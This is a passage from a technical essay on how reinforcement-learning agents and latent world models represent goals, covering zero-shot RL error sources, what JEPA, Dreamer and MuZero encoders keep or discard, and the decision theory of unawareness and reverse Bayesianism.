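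Some newer methods drop the restriction to weighted sums. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes Functional Reward Encoding, in which one neural network compresses examples of a reward into a short code and another learns how to act for each code. The designer trains both networks on a mixture of rewards based on random goals, linear functions and randomly generated neural networks. This allows a wider range of goals, but the agent's success on a new reward still depends on how well the training mixture covers it.

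### Measuring the cost of a bad fit

If the fitted reward is wrong by at most δ in every state, the total value of any policy is wrong by at most δ/(1 − γ). The agent may overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one, each by up to this amount, so its policy can be worse than the best by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). In the four-state example, δ is 2, because the agent assigns a reward of 1 to states whose true rewards are 3 and −1. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 40, which is uninformative because the rewards lie between −1 and 3, so no two policies can differ in value by more than 40.

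Di Ventura and colleagues give bounds of this kind for several zero-shot methods and separate three sources of error. *Reward error* comes from replacing the reward with one the agent can represent. *Approximation error* comes from imperfect learning. *Inference error* arises when the agent can't work out the best policy from what it has learned, for example because it searches only a limited library of policies. More data and larger networks can reduce approximation error, but they don't change the reward error of a fixed set of features.

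Di Ventura and colleagues measured these errors in a grid world of four connected rooms, with 104 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, which was small enough for them to compute every error exactly. They varied the length of the agent's internal lists. The methods had different kinds of error but comparable totals. Forward-backward representations have no separate reward error, because they don't start by fitting the reward to given features. They instead have an error from describing future visits with too few numbers, which the researchers regard as closely related. Results from one small grid world don't establish how the methods compare in general, but they are evidence that changing the method may replace one kind of error with another.

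Di Ventura and colleagues also describe a "curse of φ", where φ is their symbol for the features. Successor-feature methods usually learn the features and the successor features with different objectives, so the features are not guaranteed to be suitable for learning successor features. TD-JEPA, a 2026 method, trains both together. This makes the features easier to predict from, but training still happens before the agent knows which reward it will receive.

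A low score on a new reward doesn't show on its own that the agent's features can't express that reward, because poor performance can also have other causes. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen added random noise to what a simulated walking robot observed. The agent misidentified its task when the noise affected only the backward part B, because it uses B to turn the reward into z, and it misidentified its state when the noise affected only the forward part and the policy. Jeen also found that forward-backward agents in a maze overestimated the value of their actions more when trained on smaller, less varied datasets.

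Agents can make mistakes even when their features can express the reward exactly. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which the reward is always a weighted sum of the features, but the environment's transition probabilities also change. On new combinations of reward and transitions in a grid world, the paper's method reached a policy accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 86.7% for universal successor features. A version of the paper's network trained on varied rewards but fixed transitions reached 86.8%. The features could express all of these goals, so the errors must have come from how the agents learned to pursue them.

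## What learned world models keep, and which goals they can plan for

The agents in these grid worlds and mazes mostly received a ready-made state. A robot with a camera receives images, so it has to learn what its states are as well as how they change. Its designer usually picks a training target and lets a neural network learn which details of the images help to meet it. The network can discard details that don't help, and the agent then can't represent any goal about them, even though nobody decided to leave them out.

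*Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) describes the structure these *latent world models* share. An encoder compresses the history of observations and actions into a list of numbers called the latent state z. A predictor then estimates the next latent state from z and the agent's next action. Training adjusts both networks to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from its target. Kim arranges the targets along a spectrum, from reproducing each image to only getting values right.

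### Reconstructing the image

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn to act by practising on sequences their world model generates. The loss of its third version, DreamerV3, has four parts, as Tamassia, De Smet and Marra explain in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (2026). One measures how well a decoder can rebuild the current image from the latent state. Another measures how well the latent state predicts the reward and whether the episode continues. The other two bring the latent state the model predicts before an image arrives closer to the one it infers afterwards, and vice versa, so that the model can predict many steps ahead without new images.

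Because the decoder has to rebuild the image from the latent state, that state keeps most of what is visible, including much that no goal will need. It may still lose small objects. If a vase covers 20 of the 4,096 pixels in a small image, leaving it out makes at most 0.5% of the pixels wrong, and a model with limited capacity may reduce its reconstruction error more by encoding the wallpaper accurately.

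Researchers disagree about whether reconstruction justifies the capacity it uses. Yann LeCun has argued that it wastes that capacity on irrelevant visual detail. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, agrees that exact pixels shouldn't be the ultimate aim, but defends reconstruction as a way to find what a compressed representation has lost. For example, a designer can see that the vase is missing from the rebuilt image.

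Even if the latent state keeps information about the vase, a user can't simply give the trained model a new goal about it. The numbers in the latent state have no labels, and the only network that turns them into rewards has learned the training reward. The usual remedy is to label each stored image with the new reward and train a new reward network.

Tamassia and colleagues avoid this by training the model to predict a few labelled properties and making the reward depend only on those. In their grid-world example, the properties are the player's coordinates. If the model gives the goal's column a probability of 0.9 and its row 0.8, and treats the two as independent, the expected reward is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A user can move the goal to another square by changing the rule that maps coordinates to rewards, and the agent can plan for it without new experience. But a user can't give this agent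 a goal about which way the player faces, because the rule can use only coordinates, even if the rest of the latent state contains the player's direction.

The labels also have to mean what the user thinks they mean. If the original reward is the only training signal, the network can learn any labelling that predicts that reward, such as one that gives every square except the goal the same coordinates. The agent would then misidentify a new goal stated in those coordinates. Tamassia and colleagues therefore also train the network on the true coordinates of all or some of the squares. They warn that if it is trained on only some, the network may give a familiar label to an unfamiliar square, so the agent would expect a reward in the wrong place.

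### Predicting embeddings

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, has no decoder. The encoder turns the current image and the next one into latent states, also called embeddings. The predictor uses the current embedding and the action to predict the next embedding, and the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual embeddings. The encoder can drop anything unpredictable, such as camera noise.

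This can help planning. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) describes a simulation in which each observation mixes useful features with irrelevant ones and random noise. As tasks got longer, planning with predicted embeddings held up better than planning with predicted observations, most clearly on tasks that needed 25 steps.

The user sets a goal by supplying an image of the desired outcome. The planner encodes the image as a latent state, predicts where many candidate action sequences would lead, and chooses the one whose final latent state is closest to the goal's. Training requires no rewards, so the model isn't tied to any particular task. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, found that planning with such a model generalized better to new layouts than model-free reinforcement learning, though the model-free approach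 did best when it had plenty of high-quality data. The user can choose any outcome a camera can show, but two images with nearly the same latent state give the planner nearly the same goal.

An encoder can reduce the prediction loss to zero by mapping every image to the same latent state, so designers add another term to the loss. In LeWorldModel, a JEPA from 2026, this term makes the latent states of different images spread out evenly in all directions. It ensures that the states differ, but doesn't determine which differences between the images they record.

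*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the consequence with two balls. A white ball moves by itself and bounces off the walls, and a red ball moves only when the agent acts on it. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one. The researchers trained LeWorldModel in this environment, then compared the distance between the latent states of pairs of images with the distance each ball had moved. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red one. The latent distance to a goal image therefore carried almost no information about the red ball, and planning failed.

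This measurement concerns distances, so the latent state may still contain some information about the red ball, but a planner that relies on distance can't use it. Zhu and colleagues propose adding a small network that has to recover the positions of important objects from the latent state during training. This substantially improved planning in environments like this one, but someone has to specify in advance which objects are important, just as Tamassia and colleagues need someone to choose the labels.

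Encoders of this kind tend to capture things that change slowly or not at all, since these are the easiest to predict. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) calls this the "slow-feature shortcut". *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which every episode had its own fixed pattern of noise laid over the images. Such a pattern is perfectly predictable within an episode and differs between episodes, so encoding it satisfies both terms of the loss. The researchers could use a linear probe to read the positions of the robot's gripper and a cube from LeWorldModel's latent state when there was no noise, but could read neither position once the noise was added.

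The same thing can happen without artificial noise. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports that when little of the image responds to the agent's actions, an encoder can discard both the robot's pusher and the objects and still meet the prediction target. The paper repairs this with an *inverse-dynamics* loss, which trains a network to infer the agent's action from two successive latent states, so the encoder has to keep whatever the actions affect. With the repaired model, a small added network could plan from sentences, and the agent went to the zone named in the sentence even when a decoy stood where the target usually was. With larger encoders, the repair made the missing information readable again but did not restore planning.

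In *Representation World Model*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train the encoder mainly with an inverse-dynamics loss because they think prediction preserves too much that is irrelevant to action. Their agent averaged 98% success on four standard tasks with goal images, compared with a published 86% for LeWorldModel. In all four tasks, the goal concerns something the agent moves, such as a block or its own arm. An inverse-dynamics loss alone doesn't train an encoder to keep Zhu and colleagues' white ball, because the red ball's movement already reveals the action. An agent trained this way might reach the target but hit the white ball on the way.

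### Predicting only reward, value and policy

MuZero, which matched the best programs at Go, chess and shogi, is at the other end of Kim's spectrum. At each imagined step, its latent state only has to support predictions of the reward, the value (the total reward still to come), and the action that the agent's own search would recommend. The loss does not compare the latent state with an image.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provided a theory of such models. To evaluate a policy, an agent repeatedly applies the *Bellman update*, which replaces the value of a state by the immediate reward plus the discounted value expected at the next state:

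(T v)(s) = E[ r + γ · v(s′) ].

Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose the delivery robot's value function v is 10 for any delivery, whatever happens to the vase. The expected value after a trip on the careful route is then 10 whether the model gives a breakage rate of 0.1, gives a rate of 0.6, or has no vase in it, so all these models are equivalent for v. Suppose we add a second function that is 10 for a delivery with the vase whole and −10 for one with the vase broken. Its expected value is 8 at the true rate of 0.1 and −2 at a rate of 0.6, and it can't be evaluated in a model without vases. Only models with the right breakage rate remain equivalent for both functions.

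Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until it contains at most the true one. With 10 states and 2 actions, the transition probabilities contain 180 free numbers. Requiring the model to give correct updates for two policies that differ in every state, and for five independent functions, leaves at most 100 of them free. Requiring ten independent functions leaves none. If the rewards are known, a model that is correct for a set of functions is also correct for every weighted sum of them. One can therefore trust the model to plan for a new goal if the value functions produced during planning are such sums and the training covered the policies involved. Agents with successor features have a similar limit.

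The argument for value equivalence is that a small model shouldn't waste capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) cites evidence that models trained this way can outperform models of the same limited capacity trained to predict transitions, because they can leave out whatever is unrelated to the task. Someone who later wants to plan for a goal that involves what was left out has to retrain the model.

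MuZero's predictions were unreliable for unfamiliar behaviour, even on the task it was trained for. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on each of two simple control problems, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the video game Breakout. They compared the total reward that each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the true total. Predictions a step or two ahead were accurate, but the errors grew with the length of the sequence, even for the agent's own policy, and were larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. When the researchers removed the learned policy that normally guides MuZero's search towards promising actions, planning still worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. They concluded that the learned policy also limits planning errors by keeping the search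 to actions for which the model is accurate.

Later work suggests that more varied data wouldn't fully solve the problem. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that the MuZero loss, as people normally use it, is *uncalibrated*, meaning that a model can minimize it without having the correct dynamics or values. They also propose corrections.

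Letting rewards shape the encoder is also risky when the reward is still changing. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes a robot that infers its reward from demonstrations while it learns its world model. When the reward and value losses also trained the encoder, the latent state collapsed in four of five runs. The inferred reward then no longer distinguished the demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, and successes fell by more than half. Five runs of one system are limited evidence, but value equivalence would lead us to expect this failure, because an encoder that keeps only the information relevant to the current reward may discard what the next reward depends on.

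### What is sufficient for what

Kim states three propositions about what a latent state can be used for. All three restate or follow from known results, and together they explain much of what happened in these experiments.

**An exact belief state can be used for any reward that depends on the hidden state.** A belief state gives the probability of each possible hidden state, given everything the agent has observed and done. The robot that was 90% sure the vase behind the screen was whole valued the situation at 8. For an artist who wants shards and reverses the scores, the same belief gives −8. The robot can plan for the artist, or for anyone else whose goal depends on whether the vase is broken, without learning anything new about the vase, provided it also has correct models of how the hidden state changes and what it would observe. Recurrent models such as Dreamer only approximate such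 a belief. The belief also covers only the hidden states in the model, so a robot that distinguishes only "whole" from "broken" can't plan for a collector who cares about hairline cracks.

**Predicting observations well does not guarantee acting well.** Suppose a robot sees a red or blue label on a parcel, then puts the parcel in a box that looks like all the others. It should take red parcels to the left door and blue ones to the right, but it never sees the label again or learns whether it chose correctly. A latent state that omits the colour therefore predicts every future image as well as one that keeps it. Without the colour, though, the robot chooses the correct door only half the time, if the colours are equally common. Kim concludes that researchers should test representations and planning separately. For example, the larger encoders regained the missing information but still couldn't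 plan.

**A model can predict what it passively observes without learning what other actions would have caused.** Suppose a model learns from video of a warehouse where half the parcels are fragile. The workers know which ones, but the video doesn't show it. They send fragile parcels by a careful route and sturdy ones by a fast route, and 10% break on each. A model that predicts this video perfectly will predict 10% breakage for both routes. But if fragile parcels would break 60% of the time on the fast route, a robot that sent everything that way would break 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. The video would look the same if the route had no effect on breakage. More video of the same workers wouldn't show whether it does, but a few trial deliveries could.

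*AnyGoal* (2026) trains models on recordings of experts, then tests them on goals that require new combinations of states and actions. Predictions about moving through free space often carried over to the new goals, but predictions about contact between objects carried over much less. This was true even when the predictor received the physical state directly, so no encoder could have discarded the relevant object. In that case, the model had the right distinctions but had not learned how the objects would behave.

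### How far away the goal is

A planner can also fail when its model keeps everything and predicts perfectly. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) studied predictors built on five visual encoders, which were trained on large collections of images or video and then kept fixed. The predictors learned to control a simulated robot arm in tasks from the Meta-World benchmark.

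They first measured how far ahead the models could guide actions. They gave the model the expert's next five steps and 100 random alternatives at various points in a successful demonstration. The model predicted the result of each and compared it with an image from later in the demonstration. The *plannable range* is the largest distance to this target at which, on average, no more than 10% of the random alternatives scored better than the expert's steps. It was between five and ten steps for the five encoders, while the expert took 16 to 53 steps to complete the tasks. A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions but had the same range.

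The researchers then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which makes no prediction errors, and scored each plan by the true distance of the hand and objects from their target positions. The planner succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but 41% of the time when the target was twenty steps away and the planner still simulated only five. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so almost none of the failure at that distance came from prediction error.

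When the planner imagines only five steps towards a target twenty steps away, its score is reliable only if good actions bring the robot closer straight away. But a gripper may first have to move around an object to grasp it. The planner in this experiment failed because its score didn't track progress towards the goal. It had the right goal and a perfect model, so the goal was not inexpressible, underspecified or misidentified.

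Alrasheed and colleagues also let the best-performing model control the arm on sixteen tasks, with 20 episodes each.

| How far the planner imagines, and what it aims for | First image only | New image after every step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, final goal | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps, final goal | 36% | 52% |
| 5 steps, subgoals five steps ahead | – | 76% |

The thirty-step planner in the table used six times as much computation for its imagined steps as the five-step planner. When given the same amount of computation and a new image after every step, it still reached 47%. The nearby subgoals helped most, but they came from an expert who had already completed the same episode. In an earlier comparison, a planner with subgoals and an untrained predictor succeeded in only 0.8% of episodes, so subgoals alone don't explain the success.

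In another test, the world model chose among actions proposed by a separate policy trained to turn images and instructions into actions. This raised success from 65% to 77% on the main tasks and from 25% to 49% on close variants. On tasks with new objects or motions, success stayed near zero with or without the world model. That result doesn't show whether the world model could represent the new goals, because the policy may never have proposed an action worth choosing.

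Sommer and Schilling (2026) prove in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* that accurate prediction doesn't determine whether latent distance is a good score. Suppose the agent's latent state is (0, 0) and two goals are at (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first is closer. If we multiply the first coordinate of every latent state by 10 and adjust the predictor to match, the predictions are exactly as accurate as before. But the first goal is now at (10, 0), so the second is closer. Both models merge the same situations, so any goal expressible in one is expressible in the other, but a planner that relies on distance will reach different conclusions about which goal is closer.

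An agent can learn a better score from experience. Sommer and Schilling trained a network to estimate how many steps separate any two latent states, without changing the world model. They tested it in a simulated pair of rooms joined by a doorway, where two points on either side of the wall can be close together but many steps apart. With LeWorldModel and a standard planner, latent distance gave 84% success on the 25-step version of the task and 13% on the 100-step version. The learned score raised these rates to 100% and 73%, so the latent state evidently already contained enough information for most of these goals. But with the same planner and a different world model, the learned score did not improve success on the 100-step version (49%, compared with 52% for latent distance).

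### From competence back to a model

In all these experiments, researchers started with a model and asked which goals it could serve. In their theorem, Richens and colleagues instead start with an agent's competence at many goals and derive a model of its environment.

The method offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose we want to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. We give the agent this goal: "Either press button A now and have the door open at most k times in the next 100 pulls of the lever, or press button B now and have it open more than k times." If the true probability is 0.3, a competent agent presses B when k is 20 and A when k is 40. It switches near k = 30, which reveals the probability. Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers the whole model.

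Besides full observation and a finite number of states, the theorem assumes that transition probabilities never change and that the agent can reach every state from every other. The last condition lets the agent return to the lever as often as the bet requires, but it also excludes environments where a broken vase stays broken.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to these agents. The reconstructed probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of sub-goals the agents could handle. This suggests that the method tolerates imperfect agents, although the test covered only a very small world.

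The theorem lets us learn about a transition only from bets that involve it, and only if the agent is good at bets of that kind, so it doesn't show that a narrow agent has a rich model. A robot that is competent only at delivering parcels has never had to bet on whether a vase will break. It would deliver equally well with the right breakage rate, the wrong one or no concept of breakage, so we can't tell from its deliveries which it has. This is the behavioural counterpart of Grimm and colleagues' result that many models are equivalent for a small set of goals.

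Richens and colleagues consider the extreme case of an agent that is optimal at every goal it must achieve with its next step, but at no other goals. They prove that its choices place no useful limit on any transition probability. For example, if the agent presses A because A is more likely than B to open the door, the probabilities that A and B open it could be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.02 and 0.01.

The range of goals needn't be enormous. The proof uses only a small part of the theorem's goals, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* shows that bets between two sequences of outcomes are enough. But even an agent that can pursue many goals may lack causal knowledge. If two parts of the state always change together, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which influences the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments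 requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

It also matters whether the goals refer to hidden states or only to observations. The extension to partial observability holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the hidden states and the best strategy after the first bet is to move at random. The agent therefore needs to know the odds, but it may achieve a goal without ever finding out that it did. If the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden states. For example, a robot that we judge only by what its camera shows can pass every test without a model of the vase behind the screen.

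## Goals that are silent about possibilities not yet considered

An agent with an accurate model can still encounter something the model doesn't include. The robot that found a glued vase had an underspecified goal because nobody had decided what a glued vase was worth. Economists and philosophers use the term *unawareness* for not having considered a possibility, and they have asked how an agent's beliefs and preferences should change when it becomes aware of a new one.

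### Probability zero and unawareness

Suppose one robot is certain that nobody will ever glue a vase, and another has never considered the possibility. Neither prepares for glued vases, so they may behave alike for years. But the first robot can still have a score for glued vases, because a utility function can cover outcomes that the agent considers impossible. If one turns up, this robot can't use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs, because that would require dividing by zero. The second robot's utility function doesn't cover glued vases, so it has no score to apply when it encounters one.

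Choices can reveal the difference, as Schipper (2011), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, shows with a person who is buying a firm that may face a lawsuit. Suppose the lawsuit would cost 100, and the buyer can choose among three contracts that differ only in these payments:

| Contract | Lawsuit | No lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the buyer is liable | −100 | 0 |
| 2: the seller is liable | 0 | 0 |
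| 3: the seller is liable, but the buyer pays 10 if there is no lawsuit | 0 | −10 |

If the buyer thinks the lawsuit has probability p, the contracts are worth −100p, 0 and −10(1 − p). A buyer who is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 must think p is 0, and one who is indifferent between 2 and 3 must think p is 1, so no probability makes a buyer indifferent among all three. But a buyer who skimmed the clauses and didn't notice that a lawsuit was possible could be indifferent among them. In Schipper's model, an agent is unaware of an event exactly when it ignores both the event and its negation in its choices.

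### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

In a standard model of knowledge, events are subsets of a set of states Ω. For each event E, K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, and U(E) is the set in which it is unaware of E. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved that this framework cannot describe an agent that is unaware of some things and aware of others.

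A variation on a Sherlock Holmes story illustrates the difficulty. The dog barks if a man breaks into the house, and the cat howls if a dog breaks in. One night both animals are quiet. Holmes concludes that nobody came, but Watson draws no conclusion and still considers all three states possible: a man broke in, a dog broke in, or nobody came. Watson doesn't know that a man broke in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know, because he thinks he may be in the state where the dog barked and he knows about the man. He seems unaware of the possibility of a human intruder.

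But Watson is unaware of a human intruder only in the state where the night was quiet, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" is the same event as "the night was quiet". In every state, he knows that he doesn't know the night was quiet, so he does know something about that event. The model therefore implies, absurdly, that he is aware of his own unawareness of a human intruder.

Dekel and colleagues rule this out with three axioms:

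- *Plausibility*: if the agent is unaware of E, it doesn't know E, and it doesn't know that it doesn't know E.
- *KU introspection*: the agent never knows that it is unaware of a specific event E.
- *AU introspection*: if the agent is unaware of E, it is also unaware of being unaware of E.

A fourth condition, *necessitation*, requires the agent to know every tautology. In this framework a tautology is the event Ω, which is true in every state.

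Now suppose the agent is unaware of E in some state. By AU introspection, it is also unaware of the event U(E). By plausibility, it then doesn't know that it doesn't know U(E). But KU introspection implies that it doesn't know U(E) in any state, so "the agent doesn't know U(E)" is true everywhere and is therefore the event Ω. The agent thus fails to know Ω, which contradicts necessitation. In symbols,

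U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

Weakening necessitation doesn't help much. Suppose we require only that an agent aware of a proposition knows trivial truths about it, such as "if there was an intruder, there was an intruder". Dekel and colleagues prove that an agent unaware of even one proposition must then be unaware of every proposition and know nothing.

They trace the result to two assumptions: every state settles every proposition, and if two propositions are true in the same states, the agent knows both or neither. They suggest dropping the first, so that a proposition the agent has never considered is neither true nor false in the states it has in mind. Schipper's model, which builds on earlier work with Aviad Heifetz and Martin Meier, does this with several state spaces, some with richer vocabularies than others. A map takes each state in a richer space to a state in a poorer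 one by erasing whatever the poorer vocabulary can't describe. This map is an abstraction, so an agent in a poorer space has the same kind of limit as the vase-blind robot.

Some researchers doubt that the theorem rules out as much as its title suggests. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, point out that the proof needs the axioms to hold in every state, including states that are in the model only to represent what the agent considers possible. They construct a three-state model where, in the actual state, the axioms and necessitation hold but the agent is unaware of something. They also distinguish failing to attend to a possibility from lacking the concepts to think of it, and argue that standard models may still suit some kinds of unawareness. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, keeps the standard model but revises necessitation.

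Anyone modelling an agent that lacks a concept has to keep the agent's space of possibilities separate from their own and explain what happens when the agent's space grows.

### Expansion and refinement

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, use the example of someone deciding whether to go to the cinema. The person knows that the film will be in French or German and will be a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. If the person then realizes that the film could be a drama, two new possibilities are added to the original four, which is an *expansion*. If the person instead realizes that the dialogue could be easy or difficult to follow, each of the original four splits in two, which is a *refinement*.

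Refinement and expansion start from different failures. Before the refinement, a preference for easy dialogue could not be represented, because each possibility grouped easy films with difficult ones. Before the expansion, the person's preferences ranked thrillers and comedies correctly but did not cover dramas.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, derive both kinds of growth by defining a state as a complete list of what each available action would lead to. With two actions and two possible consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence gives 3² = 9 states, including the four old ones. Their example is syphilis, which was a new consequence of a familiar activity for Europeans after Columbus's voyages. Discovering a third action instead gives 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits according to what the new action would do. Their example is the nuclear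 chain reaction, a new way to produce two familiar consequences, electricity and explosions.

### Keeping the old ratios

When ordinary Bayesian learning rules out some possibilities, the probabilities of the rest grow in proportion. Karni and Vierø propose the same rule in reverse, so that when new possibilities appear, the probabilities of the old ones shrink in proportion and the ratios between them stay the same.

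Suppose a robot believes that the next vase it meets will be whole with probability 0.75 and broken with probability 0.25. It then realizes that the vase could be glued, and gives this a probability of 0.2. That leaves 0.8 for the old possibilities, which the robot divides three to one as before, so "whole" gets 0.6 and "broken" gets 0.2. If the robot later rules out "glued" because it learns that nobody in the building owns glue, Bayes' rule restores the original probabilities of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for "whole" and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for "broken".

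Karni and Vierø derive the rule from an axiom about preferences. If two options have the same results in all the new states, the agent must rank them as it did before. At the start, the robot is indifferent between a bet that gives it 1 unit of utility if the vase is whole and a bet that gives it 3 units if the vase is broken, because 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. Both bets give it 0 units if the vase is glued, so the robot must stay indifferent between them when it becomes aware of glued vases. This requires "whole" to remain three times as probable as "broken".

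The axiom does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. The robot could have given glued vases a probability of 0.01 or 0.5 and still kept the ratio.

### The value of a new outcome

The old preferences constrain the utility of the new outcome even less. A second axiom from Karni and Vierø requires the agent to rank gambles on the old outcomes as it did before. By their theorem, the new utility function must then agree with the old one on those gambles. No gamble on whole and broken vases includes a glued one, so any utility for a glued vase is compatible with the agent's old preferences.

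This affects choices. Suppose a whole vase is worth 10 and a broken one −10, and the robot can either go and find the vase or accept a different job worth exactly 3. At first, finding the vase is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5, so the robot goes. If u is the value of a glued vase, then after the discovery the trip is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 + 0.2u = 4 + 0.2u.

The trip is worth more than the other job's 3 only if u, the value the robot gives a glued vase, is greater than −5. A robot that treats a glued vase as nearly whole, with u = 9, still makes the trip, because the trip is worth 5.8. A robot that treats it as broken, with u = −10, takes the other job, because the trip is worth only 2. The day before, the two robots agreed about every choice they could describe, and both satisfy all of Karni and Vierø's axioms.

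When an old outcome splits, its value can help in assigning values to the parts, because the averaging rule in Demski's event-based theory limits what those values can be. A wholly new outcome has no such limit on its value.

An agent may also suspect that it has overlooked something. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) add an outcome x, meaning "none of the above", to the agent's list. In their example, a patient chooses between an established drug and a new one that did better in tests, and either could have side effects nobody has thought of. Each drug can lead to success, failure or x, which gives nine combined states, and the patient can fully describe only the four without x. Under their axioms, the patient acts as if x had a probability and a utility. A low utility represents fear of the unknown, and a high one represents excitement. A sufficiently fearful patient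 would choose the established drug.

Assigning a single value to all unimagined outcomes gives the agent a reason for caution before a discovery, but it doesn't determine what the agent should want afterwards. For the patient, one number covers every side effect they have failed to imagine, from a mild rash to a cure for baldness. Once the patient can describe a particular side effect, they need to give it a separate value.

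An agent that has bound itself to a plan may be unable to use that value. *Open-minded updatelessness* raises this problem for AI systems that make strategic commitments. Such a system might commit to a bargaining position before it has thought of the other side's attitude to fairness. The earlier it commits, the less time it has had to think of such possibilities.

### Cases where the ratios should change

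Philosophers have mostly debated the ratio rule for probabilities. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, gives two examples that have the same form but seem to require different answers.

In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, who is the only tenant you know of. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the other example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If the new possibility gets a probability of 0.2 in each case, these answers seem reasonable:

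| | Landlord or heads | Bob or lion | Other tenant or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, before | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Singer, after | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Coin, before | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Coin, after | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The probability that the singer is a tenant rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while the probability of tails stays at 0.5, as it should for a fair coin.

If the ratio rule applies to every proposition you had considered, it allows neither answer. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" both had a probability of 0.5, so they must stay equal, which leaves nothing for the other tenant. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a narrower rule, which preserves the ratio between two propositions only if the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. It counts as irrelevant if both propositions are incompatible with it. This rule gives the right answer for the singer. For the coin, it preserves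 the ratio between heads and lion, which gives 0.4 to each and 0.2 to the new possibility, so the probability that a fair coin lands tails becomes 0.6. Mahtani concludes that no purely formal restriction can handle both examples, because they differ only in what the propositions are about.

Steele and Stefánsson give counterexamples of a different kind, in which the new possibility is evidence about the old ones. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, although you had already considered both.

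They give a similar example for refinement. When you realize that a film's dialogue can be easy or difficult, you also realize that this cinema's simple-minded owner probably prefers easy films, which are more often thrillers. Suppose you at first thought thrillers and comedies were equally likely. You now think there is an 80% chance that the dialogue is easy, and that 70% of easy films and 30% of difficult ones are thrillers. The probability of a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

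Defenders of the ratio rule could reply that you already knew about the owner and were merely correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you lacked the concept connecting the owner to the genre, so becoming aware of it made the inference possible. Defenders could also reply that awareness grows first, with the ratios unchanged, and ordinary learning then changes them. Steele and Stefánsson consider separating the steps artificial, because nothing prompts the second one. They accept that the rule may be right in settings like Karni and Vierø's, where the states exclude one another, but deny that rationality requires it in general.

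Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes a different two-stage division, in which the agent first revises its set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to the new set. In Mahtani's examples, this means deciding what the old alternatives correspond to in the new set. If the old alternative to the landlord was Bob in particular, the agent should preserve the ratio between the probabilities of the landlord and Bob. If the old alternative to heads was tails in general, it should preserve the ratio between the probabilities of heads and tails. This seems to be the most promising defence, but the difficulty now lies in choosing the correspondence, which the old probabilities don't determine.

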